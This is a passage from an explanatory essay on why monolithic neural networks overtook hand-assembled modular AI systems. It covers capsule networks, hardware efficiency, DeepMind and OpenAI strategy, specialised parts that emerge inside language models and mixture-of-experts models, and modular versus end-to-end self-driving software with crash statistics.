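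Engineers could reduce this penalty. In *Accelerating Capsule Networks with Tensor Comprehensions*, Nair and Jiang (2018) used custom kernels to make training 2.2 times faster. *How to Accelerate Capsule Convolutions in Capsule Networks* (2021) reports a fourfold speed-up from reorganising the many small multiplications. But a researcher with a new idea would have to do this work before finding out whether the idea was any good. *Tensor Processing Primitives* (2021) describes the same problem with custom operations in general, which use the hardware poorly and make each experiment slow.

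Capsules also had faults that faster chips would not have fixed. In *Why Capsule Neural Networks Do Not Scale*, Mitterreiter, Koch and colleagues (2023) trained 121 variants to test whether capsules assemble parts into wholes. In one network with 16 capsules in each of its first four layers, only about seven capsules in the third layer and six in the fourth were still active after training. The others had received too weak a training signal to learn anything. The routing also hardly depended on the image. In the second and third layers, a capsule effectively had fewer than two possible targets, so the network was not matching parts to wholes anew for each image.

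The best capsule system that Mitterreiter and colleagues could find scored 60.07% on ImageNet, while the best convolutional networks and transformers scored about 90%. That gap exaggerates the difference in merit, since the leading models used far more computation. The inactive capsules are better evidence against capsules, because they appeared in tiny networks trained on images of digits, where speed was no obstacle.

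### Why identical layers run fast

Accelerators are most efficient when they do a lot of arithmetic on each number they fetch from memory. Multiplying two n by n matrices requires fetching 2n² numbers and doing about 2n³ additions and multiplications, or n operations per number. That is 8 operations per number for 8 by 8 matrices and 1,000 for 1,000 by 1,000 matrices. The chip therefore spends less of its time waiting for data when the matrices are large.

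A transformer layer consists almost entirely of large matrix multiplications. Ivanov, Dryden and colleagues (2020), in *Data Movement Is All You Need*, measured one layer of BERT, a language model from Google:

| Kind of operation | Share of the arithmetic | Share of the running time |
|---|---|---|
| Matrix multiplication | 99.80% | 61.0% |
| Normalisation, such as turning scores into shares | 0.17% | 25.5% |
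| Operations on single numbers | 0.03% | 13.5% |

Other operations run slowly on these chips. Those in the last two rows account for only 0.2% of the arithmetic but 39% of the time, and capsule routing consists largely of such operations.

Repeated layers also make a model easier to optimize. BERT's layers all have the same design, so Ivanov and colleagues could study one and apply the improvements to the rest. They made that layer 1.3 times as fast as it was in general-purpose software, and estimated that similar work could save $3.6 million on a model like GPT-3. In an agent with a separate object finder, simulator and planner, engineers would have to tune each part, and some parts would have to wait for the output of others.

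The transformer suited the chips by design. Its inventors presented it as easier to run in parallel than recurrent networks, which process a text one token at a time. In *The Scaling Hypothesis*, Branwen guesses that recurrent networks would probably have worked as well but cost much more to train. That may overrate them, since Kaplan and colleagues found that LSTMs, a type of recurrent network, made less use of earlier text than transformers did. But if Branwen is even partly right, the transformer owed some of its success to speed.

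### The hardware lottery

Hooker (2020) named this kind of luck in *The Hardware Lottery*. An idea wins the lottery if it succeeds because it suits the available hardware and software, not because it is better than the alternatives. Capsule networks are Hooker's main modern example of an idea that lost.

The essay's most striking example is deep neural networks. Researchers had backpropagation and deep convolutional networks by the end of the 1980s, but the field took about three decades to accept them as promising. Ordinary processors were badly suited to the large matrix multiplications that neural networks require, and most of the specialised machines of the 1980s and early 1990s were built for LISP and Prolog, the languages of symbolic AI. The available hardware therefore favoured symbolic AI for much of that time. In the 2000s, researchers discovered that graphics chips, developed for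 video games and animation, were good at training neural networks. In 2012 a Google team used 16,000 processor cores to train a network that could recognise cats. A year later, another team solved the same problem with two processor cores and four graphics chips.

Luck of this kind can reinforce itself. A new chip takes two to three years and $30 million to $80 million to develop, according to Hooker, so manufacturers design for models that already have paying users, which makes those models run better still. Two Google DeepMind engineers, Amir Yazdanbakhsh and Jan Wassenberg, described the same loop in Computer Architecture Today in 2025, saying that nobody uses a different kind of hardware because it has no support, and nobody supports it because it has no users. They also give the counterargument that deep learning won "fair and square", since running well on cheap, plentiful hardware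 is one of the merits of a design, much as Sutton argued.

For a company choosing what to build, that reply is right. It doesn't settle whether modular agents would have been better on other chips, which Hooker concedes is hard to test. But the hardware lottery explains less about modules in general than about capsules. Relation Networks, Slot Attention, MuZero and Dreamer consist mainly of ordinary network layers, for which good kernels existed. The Relation Network applies one small network to thousands of pairs, which a graphics chip can handle as one large multiplication. Systems that built a new network for every question were harder to run efficiently, because different questions couldn't easily share one calculation, but a faster chip would not have given NS-DR a better simulator.

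### DeepMind and OpenAI

Hardware doesn't explain why OpenAI built GPT-3 before Google built a comparable model. Google designed its own accelerators, its researchers had invented the transformer, and it owned two of the world's strongest AI laboratories, DeepMind and Google Brain.

Branwen, an independent writer, attributed the difference to belief. In this account, DeepMind expected to reach general intelligence by replicating a mammalian brain "module by module". Researchers first had to invent each module, which might then need a great deal of computation. OpenAI, which had less money and far fewer staff, bet that a simple network would acquire the same abilities if it was large enough. It had little to lose, since it could never have beaten DeepMind at DeepMind's own approach. Branwen thought Google Brain was too practical for such an expensive speculation.

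DeepMind's publications support only part of this. The 2017 paper by Hassabis and colleagues and the design of MERLIN fit the description, but Botvinick and colleagues wanted agents to learn their models of the world instead of having them built in. DeepMind also had a group whose views were close to Sutton's. David Silver, who led DeepMind's reinforcement-learning research from 2013 to 2026, had been Sutton's doctoral student, and Transformer traces his faith in trial and error to his time as Sutton's student. Silver's AlphaZero used one algorithm for several board games. By the end of 2021, DeepMind had also trained Gopher, which was larger than GPT-3.

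OpenAI's record fits Branwen's description better. Its researchers published their scaling laws in January 2020 and GPT-3 four months later. Ilya Sutskever, then its chief scientist, said that the ideas had all been there and that, besides data and computation, only "conviction" was missing. Yet Brown and colleagues wrote in the GPT-3 paper that scaling up pure text prediction would probably reach its limits and need to be combined with other methods, such as reinforcement learning. OpenAI was betting that scale would go much further than most people thought, which is a weaker claim than that scale alone would be enough.

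Lack of money did not stop DeepMind from training a model like GPT-3. Training GPT-3 took only about twice the computation estimated for AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's 2017 Go program. Branwen put the cost at roughly $5 million, and Hooker cites an estimate of more than $12 million. With Google's backing, DeepMind could have paid either sum if its leaders had wanted to spend it on text prediction.

### Google changes course

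ChatGPT's success in late 2022 pushed Google's AI laboratories to concentrate on large general-purpose models. In April 2023 Google merged Google Brain, which had invented the transformer, with DeepMind, the laboratory that had been most interested in the brain. Hassabis led the combined laboratory, Google DeepMind. Its main joint project was Gemini, a family of large models trained on text, images, audio and video, which Google released that December.

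Asked about the scaling hypothesis in *Demis Hassabis*, a 2024 podcast interview with Patel, Hassabis said that large models had clearly acquired some form of concepts and abstractions. Five or more years earlier, he said, he would have thought that this might need another algorithmic breakthrough, "maybe more like how the brain works". This is the best support for Branwen's account, because the head of the laboratory is conceding that his expectation was wrong. But Hassabis also said that neuroscience had given DeepMind inspiration and directions, not algorithms to copy one by one, so "replicating" a brain probably overstates the plan.

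He told Patel that about half of Google DeepMind's effort went into scaling and half into inventing new architectures and algorithms. He still expected a final system to combine parts, with a planner like AlphaZero's on top of a large model that the planner would use as its model of the world.

In January 2026, Kantrowitz asked Hassabis about the limits of language models in *Inside Google DeepMind’s AI Strategy*. Hassabis said the only debate left in his mind was whether large models would be "a key component or the only component". If pressed, he leaned towards thinking that one or two more big innovations were needed, and he mentioned continual learning, better memory and long-term planning. In Hassabis and Manyika (2026), *AI as the Ultimate Tool for Science*, he said such models would undoubtedly form the "backbone" of any future general system. In May he told Axios, in *DeepMind CEO*,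 that general intelligence might arrive within four years, a forecast the article attributes to growing confidence in the industry's technical path.

Hassabis runs a business that sells large models, so he has a commercial interest in praising them. That makes his remaining doubts more informative. The abilities he still finds missing are close to what the old memory and planning modules were meant to do. But he is now looking for things to add to one large network, which is not where his 2017 paper started.

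### Papers and products

Academic careers help explain why, as Clune noted, the typical paper dealt with a single building block. A new module that beats its rivals on a known benchmark can lead to a paper within months, and each author can point to a contribution. Joining ten existing modules takes years, and the result may contain nothing new except the connections. If it fails, there may be nothing to publish. So the field produced many modules tested on CLEVR but few attempts to combine them into one agent.

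Mark Saroufim, then an AI engineer at Facebook, told Software Engineering Daily (2021) that many of machine learning's cultural problems came down to personal incentives, and repeated the joke "money is all you need", a play on the title of the transformer paper. The case for blaming incentives rests mostly on individual opinions like his. GPT-3 is a partial counterexample, because its paper had 31 authors and introduced hardly any new architecture, yet won a best-paper award at NeurIPS, one of the field's main conferences. But OpenAI had paid for the work before any reviewer saw it. Companies could also have paid teams to assemble modules, and did for particular products such as driver assistance. The larger efforts to build a general agent, such as LeCun's at Meta, produced some of the modules but not a complete system.

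Companies have a different reason to prefer one model, which is that they can spread its cost over many products. If a model costs $100 million to train and serves a hundred products, each has to cover $1 million, and every improvement reaches all of them. A hand-built module for recognising kitchen objects has far fewer uses, so each must cover a larger share of its cost. Hassabis told Kantrowitz that Google was adding its models to search, email, YouTube and web browsers, and hoped to offer the same assistant on phones, computers and smart glasses. Google still had separate models for some jobs, such as generating video, but he said the plan was eventually to "converge that all into one model".

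Revenue from such products pays for the next training run. OpenAI needed this revenue more than DeepMind did because it had begun as a nonprofit funded by donations. It set up a for-profit subsidiary to raise money from investors and buy more computation. A text model that could do many jobs without retraining was much easier to sell than a collection of research modules, so a modest technical lead could turn into a large financial one.

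### Would equal money have changed the result?

Supporters of modular agents can fairly say that nobody tested them at a comparable scale. Ha and Schmidhuber trained the main parts of their world model on a single GPU. No one spent as much as GPT-3 cost, let alone its successors, on a single agent with separate modules for objects, physics, memory and planning.

The usual reply is that the small versions gave investors little reason to pay for large ones. Capsules fell behind on colour photographs, Aloe outperformed NS-DR within a year, and module networks struggled with human-written questions. Investors in 2020 also had a scaling curve for GPT-3 but none for an assembled agent.

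Hooker's history shows the danger in this reply. A cautious investor in 1990 could have used it to argue against neural networks, whose poor results on small machines poorly predicted their results on large ones. Tay and colleagues also found that rankings can change with size, though mostly not in favour of strong built-in assumptions. DreamerV3, the most promising case for modules, did improve with size, but its developers put most of the next version into one transformer.

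Some hand-assembled systems did get a great deal of computation. AlphaGo Zero, for example, combined a trained network with a search procedure that people had designed. It became far better at Go than any person, but it didn't become a general agent. The system was built to learn only from games of Go, so at least in this case, more computation would not have produced other abilities, such as reading.

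A shortage of money therefore explains why nobody knows how far a large modular agent would have got, but it is less convincing as the main reason monolithic models won. DeepMind had the money, the staff and a serious interest in brain-like modules for a decade, and its researchers were moving towards large general networks before the merger. Without OpenAI's bet the change might have come some years later, but Google already had the transformer and the chips to train it on.

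Investors have since become much more willing to fund alternatives. By July 2026, World Labs had raised $1 billion and Odyssey, another world-model company, had raised $310 million, in addition to the sums that went to AMI Labs and Ineffable Intelligence. Most of this money is going to systems that learn nearly everything from data, not to agents assembled from parts. Odyssey's chief executive, Oliver Cameron, told the publication Transformer that current general-purpose world models are "sort of GPT-2 equivalents". To improve as much as language models did between GPT-2 and GPT-3, they will need far more data, ideally first-person video of ordinary tasks. The web has much less of this video than text, so start-ups are paying people to wear cameras on their foreheads while they cook and do the laundry.

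## Specialised parts that form inside monolithic models

Training may have divided the work inside large language models much as the designers of modular agents had wanted to. Neuroscientists have found that the human brain has separate networks of regions for language, for reasoning about other minds, for reasoning about physical objects, and for formal work such as arithmetic, logic and computer code. In *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026) looked for the same four divisions in six models with 24 to 123 billion parameters.

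The study used 46 tasks: 8 on language, 20 on formal reasoning, 9 on physical reasoning and 9 on social reasoning. A language task might involve supplying the right form of a verb, a physical task judging whether an object floats or sinks, and a social task judging how Ali feels after losing a competition.

### Attribution patching

Besides self-attention, each transformer layer has a feed-forward part, which processes each token's vector separately. Han and colleagues studied the units in these parts, which they call neurons. Their smallest model has 1.3 million neurons and their largest has 2.5 million. Changing one neuron at a time and rerunning the model would take far too long, so they used attribution patching, which estimates the effects of all these changes at once.

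The method needs pairs of prompts that differ in one detail. "The keys on the table" should continue with "are", and "The key on the table" with "is". For this pair, it works as follows:

1. Run the model on both prompts and record the activity of every neuron.
2. Use backpropagation to calculate how much a small change in each neuron's activity would shift the model's preference between "are" and "is".
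3. Multiply the two results:

attribution = (activity for "keys" − activity for "key") × slope of the preference

Suppose a neuron has an activity of 3.0 for "keys" and 0.5 for "key", and its slope is 0.2. Its attribution is (3.0 − 0.5) × 0.2 = 0.5. A second neuron might respond to the plural just as strongly, but if nothing later in the model uses its signal to choose the verb, its slope is zero and so is its attribution. Han and colleagues added up each neuron's attributions over all the pairs in a task and kept the top 0.1% of neurons, between 1,311 and 2,523 depending on the model.

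### Four domains in six models

Han and colleagues measured the overlap between two tasks by dividing the number of neurons on both lists by the number on at least one. The overlap averaged 12.9% for tasks in the same domain and 3.0% for tasks in different domains. With lists of 2,000 neurons, these averages correspond to about 460 and 120 shared neurons.

Attribution patching only estimates what a neuron does, so the researchers also disrupted the neurons directly. They took the top neurons for one task and ran the model on another, giving those neurons the activity they would have had on the alternative prompt, which has the opposite answer. If the second task depends on the same neurons, this pushes the model towards the wrong answer. Accuracy fell by 25.9 percentage points when the two tasks came from the same domain and by 2.5 points when they didn't.

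| Domain | Overlap within the domain | Overlap with other domains | Points lost on other tasks in the domain | Points lost on tasks in other domains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language | 9.9% | 1.0% | 20.4 | 0.5 |
| Formal reasoning | 14.2% | 3.1% | 32.0 | 3.0 |
| Physical reasoning | 12.7% | 4.7% | 16.0 | 4.1 |
| Social reasoning | 8.6% | 3.0% | 7.9 | 2.0 |

In one demonstration, researchers asked a model how a rubber band left in a hot car for days would differ from one kept at room temperature. With its language neurons switched off, the model got the physics right but made grammatical mistakes. It wrote good English but drew the wrong conclusions when its physical-reasoning neurons were switched off instead.

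Han and colleagues repeated the overlap analysis on the 124-million-parameter version of GPT-2. It did well on the language tasks but got only 3% to 9% of the reasoning pairs right, where chance was 25%. Its language neurons were partly separate from the rest, but the three kinds of reasoning did not separate. Han and colleagues conclude that the division depends on whether a model can solve the tasks. GPT-2 had the same prompts as the other models, so the wording of the prompts is less likely to have produced the division. But GPT-2 mostly chose the same answer to both versions of a reasoning problem, so the method had little to trace. It was also hundreds of times smaller than most of the other models, so size alone could explain the difference.

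A more convincing test directly compared neuron overlap with prompt wording. When an algorithm sorted the tasks into four groups by neuron overlap, the groups matched the four domains with a score of 0.78, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is chance. Sorting the tasks by prompt similarity scored 0.39 at best.

### How separate are the parts?

The separation is clearest among the few most important neurons. Among the top 0.05%, overlap within a domain was 5.4 times the overlap across domains, but among the top 5% it was only 1.4 times. Some of this difference arises because longer lists inevitably overlap more, but disrupting the neurons showed the same pattern. In one 32-billion-parameter model, disrupting the top 5% lowered performance by 43.0 points within a domain and 16.6 points across domains. Most of the neurons that contribute to a task are therefore much less specialised than the most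 important ones.

Even among the top 0.1% of neurons, two tasks in the same domain share less than a quarter, so a domain is a loose group of parts rather than a single module. Tasks in different domains aren't fully separate either. They share 120 of their top 2,000 neurons, while two random lists of that size from a model with two million neurons would share only about two. The neurons for all four domains are mostly in the same middle and late layers, although language also has many in the early ones.

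The average loss of 25.9 points depends heavily on formal reasoning, which supplies about two thirds of the same-domain pairs. If each domain counted equally, the average would be 19 points. For social reasoning, the difference between disrupting its own tasks and those of other domains wasn't statistically significant. The loss also depends on how the neurons are disrupted. Feeding them the signal for the opposite answer actively misleads the model. When Han and colleagues set them to their average activity instead, the loss in the 32-billion-parameter model dropped from 32.9 to 8.0 points for formal reasoning and from 14.9 to 1.8 for physical reasoning. The loss was still larger within domains than across them.

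Han and colleagues sorted the tasks by what neuroscientists know about each brain network, and they acknowledge that many of the tasks have never been tested in a brain scanner. The sorting algorithm didn't receive the domain labels, which strengthens the result, but it had to produce exactly four groups. The results support a division that resembles the one in the brain, but they don't show that four is the natural number of parts.

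### Studies that find less separation

*Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?* (Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle, 2025) compared whole circuits instead of the top neurons. A circuit here is a small set of connections that preserves at least 85% of a model's performance on a task when every other connection carries signals from a different prompt. The study covered ten tasks in five models with 2 to 8 billion parameters. Five of the tasks tested the form of language, such as verb agreement, and five tested its use, such as tracking which object is in which box.

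The circuits for two tasks on form had a median overlap of 15%, compared with 11% for a task on form and one on use. These figures hardly show a distinct language part, and every circuit also included all of the model's feed-forward layers. The division was easier to see when Hanna and colleagues ran one task's circuit on another task. Circuits typically recovered 11% to 14% of the model's performance on other tasks of the same kind, and 1% to 5% on tasks of the other kind. Two circuits can evidently do similar work with mostly different connections, so counting shared parts may understate how far a model has specialised.

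Jamaa, AlKhamissi and colleagues (2025) report a more negative result in *Evaluating Contrast Localizer for Identifying Causal Units in Social & Mathematical Tasks*. They used a method from brain imaging to find units that are more active in one condition than in another. To find units for reasoning about minds, they compared ten stories about false beliefs with ten about outdated photographs. For mathematics, they compared hard sums with easy ones. They then set the top 1% of units to zero in 11 language models. Removing the "mathematics" units damaged reasoning about other minds more than removing the units selected for that reasoning.

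This may reflect the method more than the models. A unit can be very active without affecting the answer, which is why attribution patching includes the slope. Setting units to zero can put a network in a state that never occurs in normal use. Still, social reasoning is also the weakest of Han and colleagues' four domains. *Discovering Functionally Selective Brain Regions with a Deep Topographic Multimodal Model* (2026) found units selective for reasoning about minds in a model trained to develop a brain-like layout, but their selectivity score was 0.15, compared with 0.54 for units selective for demanding mathematics. Intuitive psychology was one of the abilities that Lake and colleagues most wanted in an agent, but there is little evidence so far that training produces a specialised part for it.

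In *Unraveling the cognitive patterns of Large Language Models through module communities*, Bhandari, Chen and Gao (2025) tested whether further training works better when it targets specialised parts. They grouped the components of Llama 2 and related models by the skills they supported. Each group supported a distinct mixture of skills, but the mixtures didn't match standard categories such as memory or social cognition. Training only the components linked to a skill gave no clear advantage over training the same number chosen at random, and training all of them worked best. Learning in these models seems to use the whole network, whereas an engineer who replaces a module in a hand-assembled system expects the change to stay in that module.

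### Learning the same function twice

A designed system can reuse one module for many purposes. NS-VQA, for example, used one counting function for every question that involved counting. In *Are Neural Nets Modular?*, Csordás, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber (2020) tested whether ordinary networks learn to reuse parts in this way.

Researchers trained a network, froze its weights, and then trained a mask that keeps or removes each weight, with the aim of preserving one function using as few weights as possible. The remaining weights are the part of the network that performs that function. A network that had learned both to add and to multiply had specialised, using partly different weights for the two operations, especially in the middle layers.

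Csordás and colleagues trained networks to take four numbers, a, b, c and d, and output a + b and c + d. One adder would have been enough for both sums. They then removed all the weights that the first sum needed. In a recurrent network, accuracy on the first sum dropped from 100% to 2% while accuracy on the second stayed at 100%, so the network had learned addition twice, in separate places.

One proposed explanation for the duplicate adders is that sharing one requires routing. The network would have to bring both pairs of numbers to the same weights in the same form, then send each result to a different output. In an ordinary network, the weights that move information also transform it, which makes routing hard to learn. Duplication wastes data, because each copy learns only from its own examples. It can also hurt generalisation. In a test with commands such as "jump twice", the networks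 relied on weights specific to certain combinations of words, even though the same rules covered all of them.

These were small networks, and transformers avoid some of the problem. A transformer applies the same weights to every token, so a function learned at one position in a text is available at all the others. But each layer has its own weights, so the model may have to learn a function twice if it needs it at two depths. Han and colleagues found that models use the same neurons for arithmetic problems written in digits and in words, which suggests that large models do reuse some parts. Reuse is still the clearest advantage of hand-built modules, because their designers can use the same module wherever it is needed.

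### Mixture-of-experts models

Many large language models now have separate parts by design. In a mixture-of-experts model, each layer has many small feed-forward networks, called experts, in place of one large one. A router chooses a few of them for each token. Lasy, Cai and Ayonrinde (2026), in *RouterInterp*, give the usual formula:

y = Σ gᵢ(x) Eᵢ(x), summed over the k experts with the highest gᵢ(x)

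Here x is the token's vector, Eᵢ(x) is the output of expert i, and gᵢ(x) is the share the router gives it. Suppose a layer has four experts and the router scores them 2, 1, 0 and −1. The router converts these scores to shares as in self-attention, giving 64%, 24%, 9% and 3%. If k is 2, the layer runs only the first two experts and adds 0.64 times the first output to 0.24 times the second. Real models have more experts. OLMoE, a small open model, has 64 per layer and uses 8 for each token.

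Mixture-of-experts models are attractive because they save computation, using as little as 2% to 15% of their parameters on each token in some cases. Developers train the router together with the experts. They usually add a penalty for uneven use to prevent module collapse, which Kirsch and colleagues described in small modular networks. Developers choose the number and size of the experts but don't assign a task to any of them.

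Researchers have mostly found that the same experts handle many subjects, rather than one handling medicine and another law, as the name suggests. In *The Illusion of Specialization*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026) sorted exam questions into nine subject areas and compared the experts that three models used most in each. The overlap between subjects was about 87%. A small "standing committee" of experts did most of the processing in every subject, apparently handling sentence structure and the framework of the reasoning, while less-used experts supplied subject knowledge. The true overlap may be lower, because Wang and colleagues normally measured routing at the last token of a question, where exam questions in all subjects look much alike.

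For each expert, Lasy and colleagues grouped by meaning the 20 input features that best predicted when the router would choose it. In two models, these features fell into about 11 clusters on average, compared with about 17 for features assigned at random. An expert that covered one subject should have a single cluster, so experts are more like bundles of several unrelated small specialities. *The Expert Strikes Back* (Herbst, Wermter and Lee, 2026) describes experts as specialists in narrow operations, such as closing brackets in LaTeX, a typesetting language. The two accounts are compatible if one expert performs several narrow operations for different kinds of text.

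Experts can specialise by subject, but they seem to need training that encourages it. *EMO* (2026) reports that in standard models, tokens that take similar routes tend to be words of the same type, such as prepositions or proper names. A different training method, which used no subject labels, produced experts that specialised by subject and topic. Developers could then use a small group of these experts for one subject.

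### What training gains from dividing the work

Han and colleagues think specialisation protects a model from interference. Predicting the end of a detective novel may require logic, an understanding of motives and some knowledge of how bullets travel, all at once. If the same neurons did all three jobs, their signals would interfere with each other, and learning more about bullets could damage what the model had learned about motives. Lasy and colleagues use a similar argument to explain why one expert combines unrelated specialities. Topics that rarely occur together can share an expert without interfering, because the model rarely has to handle them at the same time.

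Neither study trains a model that can't specialise to measure how much worse it does. The best evidence that dividing the work well helps comes from Mittal and colleagues' small networks, which usually did better when each rule had its own module. Mixture-of-experts models also have the practical benefit of needing less computation for their size. Specialisation can therefore be useful even though designing it by hand did not produce a general agent.

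The parts that form in training also differ from the ones designers planned, and the differences may explain why training worked better. In Han and colleagues' models, language and physical reasoning have no fixed interface between them. They share layers and some neurons, and training can shift the boundary one weight at a time. Physics and psychology were obvious candidates for modules in a general agent in 2016, but training can also produce parts that no designer would have proposed then, such as one for closing brackets in LaTeX.

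## Where assembled systems are still used

Training can divide the work inside a network, but people still choose at least some of the parts in several successful systems. Self-driving cars allow the most direct comparison of modular and end-to-end systems, because companies have built both for the same job.

### The classic driving pipeline

According to *To New Beginnings* (2025), a survey of driving software, such software usually has four modules: sensing, perception, planning and control. Perception traditionally has separate stages of its own. For a car coming up behind a cyclist, the whole chain might work like this:

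1. Detection finds the cyclist in the latest sensor data and draws a box around them.
2. Tracking matches the box to earlier ones and works out the cyclist's speed.
3. Forecasting predicts where the cyclist may go next, such as straight on or out around a parked van.
4. Planning chooses a path and speed for the car that keep clear of those predictions.
5. Control turns the path into steering, acceleration and braking.

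Separate teams can build and test these stages. After a crash, investigators can read each stage's output, as they did after an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in 2018.

Modular driving systems have the disadvantages of any chain of modules. If the detector passes on only a box and a speed, the planner can't take into account that a cyclist has just glanced over their shoulder. Guan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, add that each stage is optimized for its own target, which may have little to do with driving well. A detector's score might drop as much for missing a parked car behind a fence as for missing a child at the kerb. A forecaster can also produce predictions that the planner can't use well.

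### UniAD keeps the stages and trains them together

In *Planning-oriented Autonomous Driving*, Hu, Yang and colleagues (2023) kept the stages but changed how they learn and what passes between them. Their system, UniAD, first combines images from several cameras into one grid of features that represents the scene from above. Four transformer modules then track road users, map the lanes, forecast how those road users will move, and predict which patches of ground will be occupied. A planner uses their results to choose the car's path.

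The modules mainly exchange vectors, one for each road user, instead of boxes, so training can use errors in the planned path to adjust what the modules exchange. Each module also has its own labelled targets, so people can still display its output on a map. Hu and colleagues trained tracking and mapping first, for 6 passes through the data, then all the modules together for 20. They found this more stable than training everything together from the start.

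They also trained versions with fewer modules. The table compares the planned paths with recordings of human driving.

| Version | Average distance from the human driver's path | Collision rate of planned paths |
|---|---|---|
| Shared network with a separate output for each task | 1.15 m | 0.94% |
| Planner without the other modules | 1.13 m | 0.77% |
| Planner with tracking, mapping and motion forecasts | 1.01 m | 0.72% |
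| All modules | 1.00 m | 0.43% |

The planner without other modules is the closest of these to a pure end-to-end system, and its collision rate was nearly twice that of the full system. The version that trained one network on all the tasks but kept their outputs separate did worst, so the modules helped only when they fed into the planner.

Some of the improvement in the last row probably comes from a hand-written optimisation step. When UniAD runs, this step pushes the planned path away from areas that the occupancy module predicts will be occupied. In a separate test, it cut the average collision rate from 0.73% to 0.53% but moved the planned paths slightly further from those of the human drivers.

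*End-To-End Planning of Autonomous Driving in Industry and Academia* (2024) points out that Hu and colleagues evaluated UniAD only in open loop, meaning on recordings that don't respond to the planner. If a planner drifts slightly to the left, the next recorded frame puts the car back where the human driver was. On a real road the drift would continue, and the car could end up in situations missing from its training data. Guan and colleagues therefore consider distance from a recorded path weak evidence of safe driving.

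### Tesla and Wayve

Tesla used to have a modular system too. Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla’s self-driving systems are more similar than people think* quotes Tesla's head of AI, Ashok Elluswamy, as saying that the company liked the modular approach because it was "so much easier to debug", but found it very hard to write human values down as code. Tesla then replaced its old code with an end-to-end network. If a deep puddle covers the lane and the oncoming lane is empty, most drivers would go around it. A programmer would have to specify how much splashing justifies how much time on the wrong side of the road, and then do the same for thousands of other trade-offs. Teslarati's *Tesla VP explains why end-to-end AI is the future of self-driving* reports Elluswamy's argument that a network can learn such judgements from real driving.

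Wayve, a British start-up, has trained a single network for the whole driving task since 2017, partly because it sells its software to many carmakers. Its chief executive, Alex Kendall, says in Sequoia Capital's *How End-to-End Learning Created Autonomous Driving 2.0* that a separate network for each application would overload the company, so it needs to spread its costs over "one large intelligence". But Wayve's diagram of its design also includes a "safety expert sub-system". Understanding AI suspects that both Wayve and Tesla understate how modular their systems are because investors like the comparison with language models.

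Guan and colleagues note that many driving systems now called end-to-end still have objects, maps or safety filters in the middle. They are called end-to-end because their developers train those parts for the final driving decision.

### Waymo's few large parts

Waymo, Alphabet's self-driving company, moved in the same direction but stopped earlier. Early systems in the industry had one module for pedestrians, another for cars and another for traffic lights. In Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026), the company calls this "modular spaghetti" that nobody can maintain at scale, and says that fewer, larger models let the data determine what is relevant. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes what the company uses instead:

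- A sensor encoder combines camera, lidar and radar data for fast reactions. Lidar measures distances with laser light.
- A vision-language model, trained using Google's Gemini, interprets unusual scenes more slowly. If a vehicle is on fire ahead, the lane may be physically clear, but this model can prompt the car to turn around.
- A decoder uses the output of both to predict what other road users will do and to propose a path.
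- A separate validation layer checks every proposed path against physical limits and traffic laws, and can stop the car from following it.

Waymo trains the first three parts end to end, so training can adjust both the sensor encoder and the vision-language model to correct an error in the proposed path. These parts exchange learned vectors, but the system also produces readable lists of objects and road features. Dmitri Dolgov, the company's co-chief executive, told Understanding AI that the vectors are necessary because nobody can list a set of variables sufficient for good driving. Engineers and the validation layer can check the readable lists. For example, if engineers know that a scene contains six pedestrians, they can see whether the encoder found all six.

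Waymo has also tried a single model. EMMA, a research system based on Gemini, planned a path directly from camera images, but it needed too much computation and estimated the positions of objects poorly. Dolgov called such a design "wildly inadequate" for full autonomy at scale, though as a competitor, he has a commercial reason to criticize it. Waymo's research head, Dragomir Anguelov, said more cautiously that there was "no consensus yet" on whether a driving system should be one component.

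### Safety records in late 2026

The best independent evidence on Waymo comes from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American research body funded by car insurers. Its paper *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) uses crash reports that companies filed from 2021 to 2024 and counts only crashes that a person would probably have reported to the police. Waymo's cars had 64 of these in about 50 million driverless miles, or 1.3 per million miles, which was 68% below the rate for human drivers in the same places. Waymo's rate was 76% lower in Phoenix but only 35% lower in San Francisco. In Austin, where the sample was small, it was 4% higher.

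Waymo's own figures are more recent and more favourable. Over 270 million driverless miles up to June 2026, the company reports 82% fewer crashes with injuries than human drivers would have had, and 95% fewer with serious injuries.

No comparable figure exists for Tesla, because companies have to report crashes to the US road-safety regulator but not the miles their cars drive. IIHS found that only Waymo volunteered its driverless mileage. Tesla's driverless car, the Cybercab, had eight crashes in the two months after its launch (Loynds, 2026, *Tesla's Cybercab Has Crashed 8 Times Already, Electrek Reports*). Webtekno's *Tesla'nın Robotaksileri İçin İlk İki Ay Pek de İyi Geçmedi* adds that four happened in driverless service, at about 8 km/h or less, and that both crashes with injuries happened in faster tests with a driver on board. The rate for the four driverless crashes would be 4 per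 million miles if the cars had driven a million miles, but 40 per million if they had driven 100,000. Some of these low-speed crashes might not count under the IIHS method.

Most of Tesla's driving data comes from customers' cars running Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, which requires a person to watch the road and take over when necessary. Tesla says that FSD has nine times fewer major collisions than human drivers. *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans* (Motorhead, 2026), from a newsletter critical of the company, reports 950 crashes with airbags deployed in Tesla's driver-assistance data for January to September 2026, about 2.7 times as many as a year earlier. It also reports that crashes rose faster than miles. Part of the rise may reflect harder roads, since the share of miles driven off highways rose from 36% to 42%. *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more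 fatal crashes* (Hill and Parkinson, 2026) reports three further deadly crashes found in federal filings, but the public versions of those filings are redacted.

Even with good mileage data, the comparison would say little about modules, because the two companies differ in so many other ways:

| | Waymo | Tesla |
|---|---|---|
| Sensors | Cameras, lidar and radar | Cameras only, eight on the Cybercab |
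| Detailed maps made in advance | Yes | No |
| Network | A few large parts, trained together | Described as one end-to-end network |
| Driverless service | More than ten US cities | Cybercab service launched in Austin |
| Other use | – | Supervised driving in customers' cars |

Lidar and maps alone could account for a large difference in crashes. Waymo has also abandoned most of the old pipeline's modules and trains the rest jointly, so it isn't an example of that pipeline. Its record shows that a system with a few designed parts and a separate check can drive more safely than people, but nobody has shown that a single network with the same sensors and maps would do worse.

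### Search in AlphaGo and Stockfish

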